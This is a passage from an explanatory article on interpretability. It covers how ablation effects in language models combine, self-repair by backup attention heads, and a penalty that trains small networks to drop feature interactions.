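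*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports that ablating a group of 21 heads in the vision-language model Qwen-VL 7B changed some answers, and that in 85.5% of these cases ablating any one of the heads alone did not. As with accuracy, this can happen without any interaction in the logits. If each head adds 0.5 to a margin of 5, removing one head doesn't change the answer, but removing all 21 does.

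A network can also be additive across its components without being additive across its input features. The network 1 + h₁ + h₂ is a plain sum of its hidden units, so ablating them reveals no interaction between them. But its outputs for the four inputs are 2, 1, 1 and 2, which give an interaction of 2 between a and b.

This distinction matters for an influential account of how language models recall facts, *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024). The paper examines prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" in the model Pythia-2.8b. Some attention heads raised the logits of facts about the subject, such as Italy and Rome, while others raised the logits of many countries. Some heads did both, and the feedforward layers also favoured answers of the right type. The paper describes recall as additive because different components each support the correct answer and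 their contributions add up.

A rule that is additive in subject and relation can answer many such questions. One such rule gives each answer one point if it fits the subject and one if it fits the relation. For the Colosseum and "country", Italy gets two points, while Rome and France get one each. The same scoring works for the Colosseum's city and for the Eiffel Tower's country and city, without any component for a particular combination. But an additive rule cannot give the correct countries of birth and death for both a person who was born in France and died in Italy and a person who was born in Italy and died in France, because changing "born" to "died" would have to shift the scores toward Italy for the first person and toward France for the second.

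Chughtai and colleagues present evidence about the components' contributions, some of which depended on both the subject and the relation in the prompt. Subject heads often retrieved the same fact whatever the relation, such as "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the correct answer was a country, but the relation sometimes affected where these heads attended. Early results also suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

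In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) later found that each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added in five of seven families of language models. The average cosine similarity between the contributions of neighbouring layers was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction, so a layer's own contribution is a poor estimate of its total effect.

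### Compensation for ablated components

When an experimenter ablates a component, later components may change in ways that limit the damage. Researchers named this the Hydra effect in 2023, and many now call it self-repair. In a well-known example, GPT-2 small uses three attention heads that favour "Mary" to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three heads lowers the margin between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups as well causes 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

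Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by ablating each head twice, once with the three main heads present and once with them removed. The change in the head's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with the removed heads, including those among three or four components. Ranking heads by how much their effect grew identified the known backups with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact network scored 0.67. With the normalisation divisors fixed, the score rose to 0.98 and the backups kept about 80% of their growth, so rescaling was not the main cause of that growth.

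A component can appear to compensate for another's removal without switching on in response. Suppose one component adds 10 to the correct answer's score, and a later one always adds −0.3 times the first one's output, for a total of 7. Removing the first component reduces both contributions to zero, so the score falls by 7 instead of 10, as if something had offset 3 points of the loss. Removing only the second raises the score by 3. If these effects were additive, removing both components would lower the score by 4, but it lowers it by 7, so the components interact under ablation. Even so, if the first component's output is proportional to an input feature, the whole network is still linear in that feature.

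In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that most compensation is proportional to the change in the signal. A single ablation cannot show whether a component responds in proportion or switches on, so they reduced the signal in steps, from its normal strength through zero to its reverse. They tested four language models on true-or-false statements. Of 81 later directions that the signal could reach, 68 responded along a reliable straight line, and 52 of these opposed the signal. Lines fitted to three strengths also predicted the responses at two others fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads tested on the name task followed the same pattern. The straight line held only within the signal's normal range. The researchers also selected the directions in the four larger models for writing words related to truth or falsity, so other kinds of component may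 behave differently.

Compensation also varies with model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to remove 0.5 logits of direct support in each model. The rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits in a model with 410 million parameters, more than was lost, while in one with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the 0.5 remained lost. A difference in ablation effects between models can therefore reflect how well each network compensates for losing a component, rather than how important the component is.

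### Training a network to drop its interactions

A real interaction in the output may contribute little to a network's accuracy. Di Cecco tested this by adding a penalty to the training loss equal to λ times the mean square of D_i over random pairs of inputs, where λ sets the penalty's strength. In the main experiment, a network with one hidden layer of 64 units predicted California house prices from eight features.

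| λ | Mean squared interaction | Mean squared error on test data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.370 |
| 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.399 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.423 |
| 300 | 0.00011 | 0.470 |

The weakest penalty removed 91% of the measured interaction and increased the error by only 0.008. Removing nearly all of it increased the error by 0.100, or 27%. The unpenalised network therefore contained many interactions that were hardly necessary for the task, as well as some that were necessary.

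Part of the reason may be that swapping features between rows creates impossible inputs, such as a Californian house in the Pacific. Outputs for these inputs do not affect the test error, so training can remove an interaction there without raising that error.

The initial size of an interaction barely predicted its final size. In one run, longitude's interactions with the other features started among the largest and fell by a factor of about 1,500. The interactions of average household occupancy started as the smallest, fell by a factor of only six and ended as the largest. Across 20 runs on four datasets, the rank correlation between a feature's initial and final interaction averaged 0.25 and ranged from −0.26 to 0.81. Keeping only the largest interactions when simplifying a network may therefore discard some that are needed for the task.

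On some small datasets, the penalty improved accuracy. On the wine-quality data, values of λ from 0.3 to 3 reduced the test error in all ten runs, which suggests that the network had used some interactions to fit noise. A penalised network also outperformed an ordinary one on three medical datasets with fewer than 800 patients each. All these experiments used small networks and tables with at most 13 features, so they do not show how many of the interactions in a large language or image model are equally dispensable.
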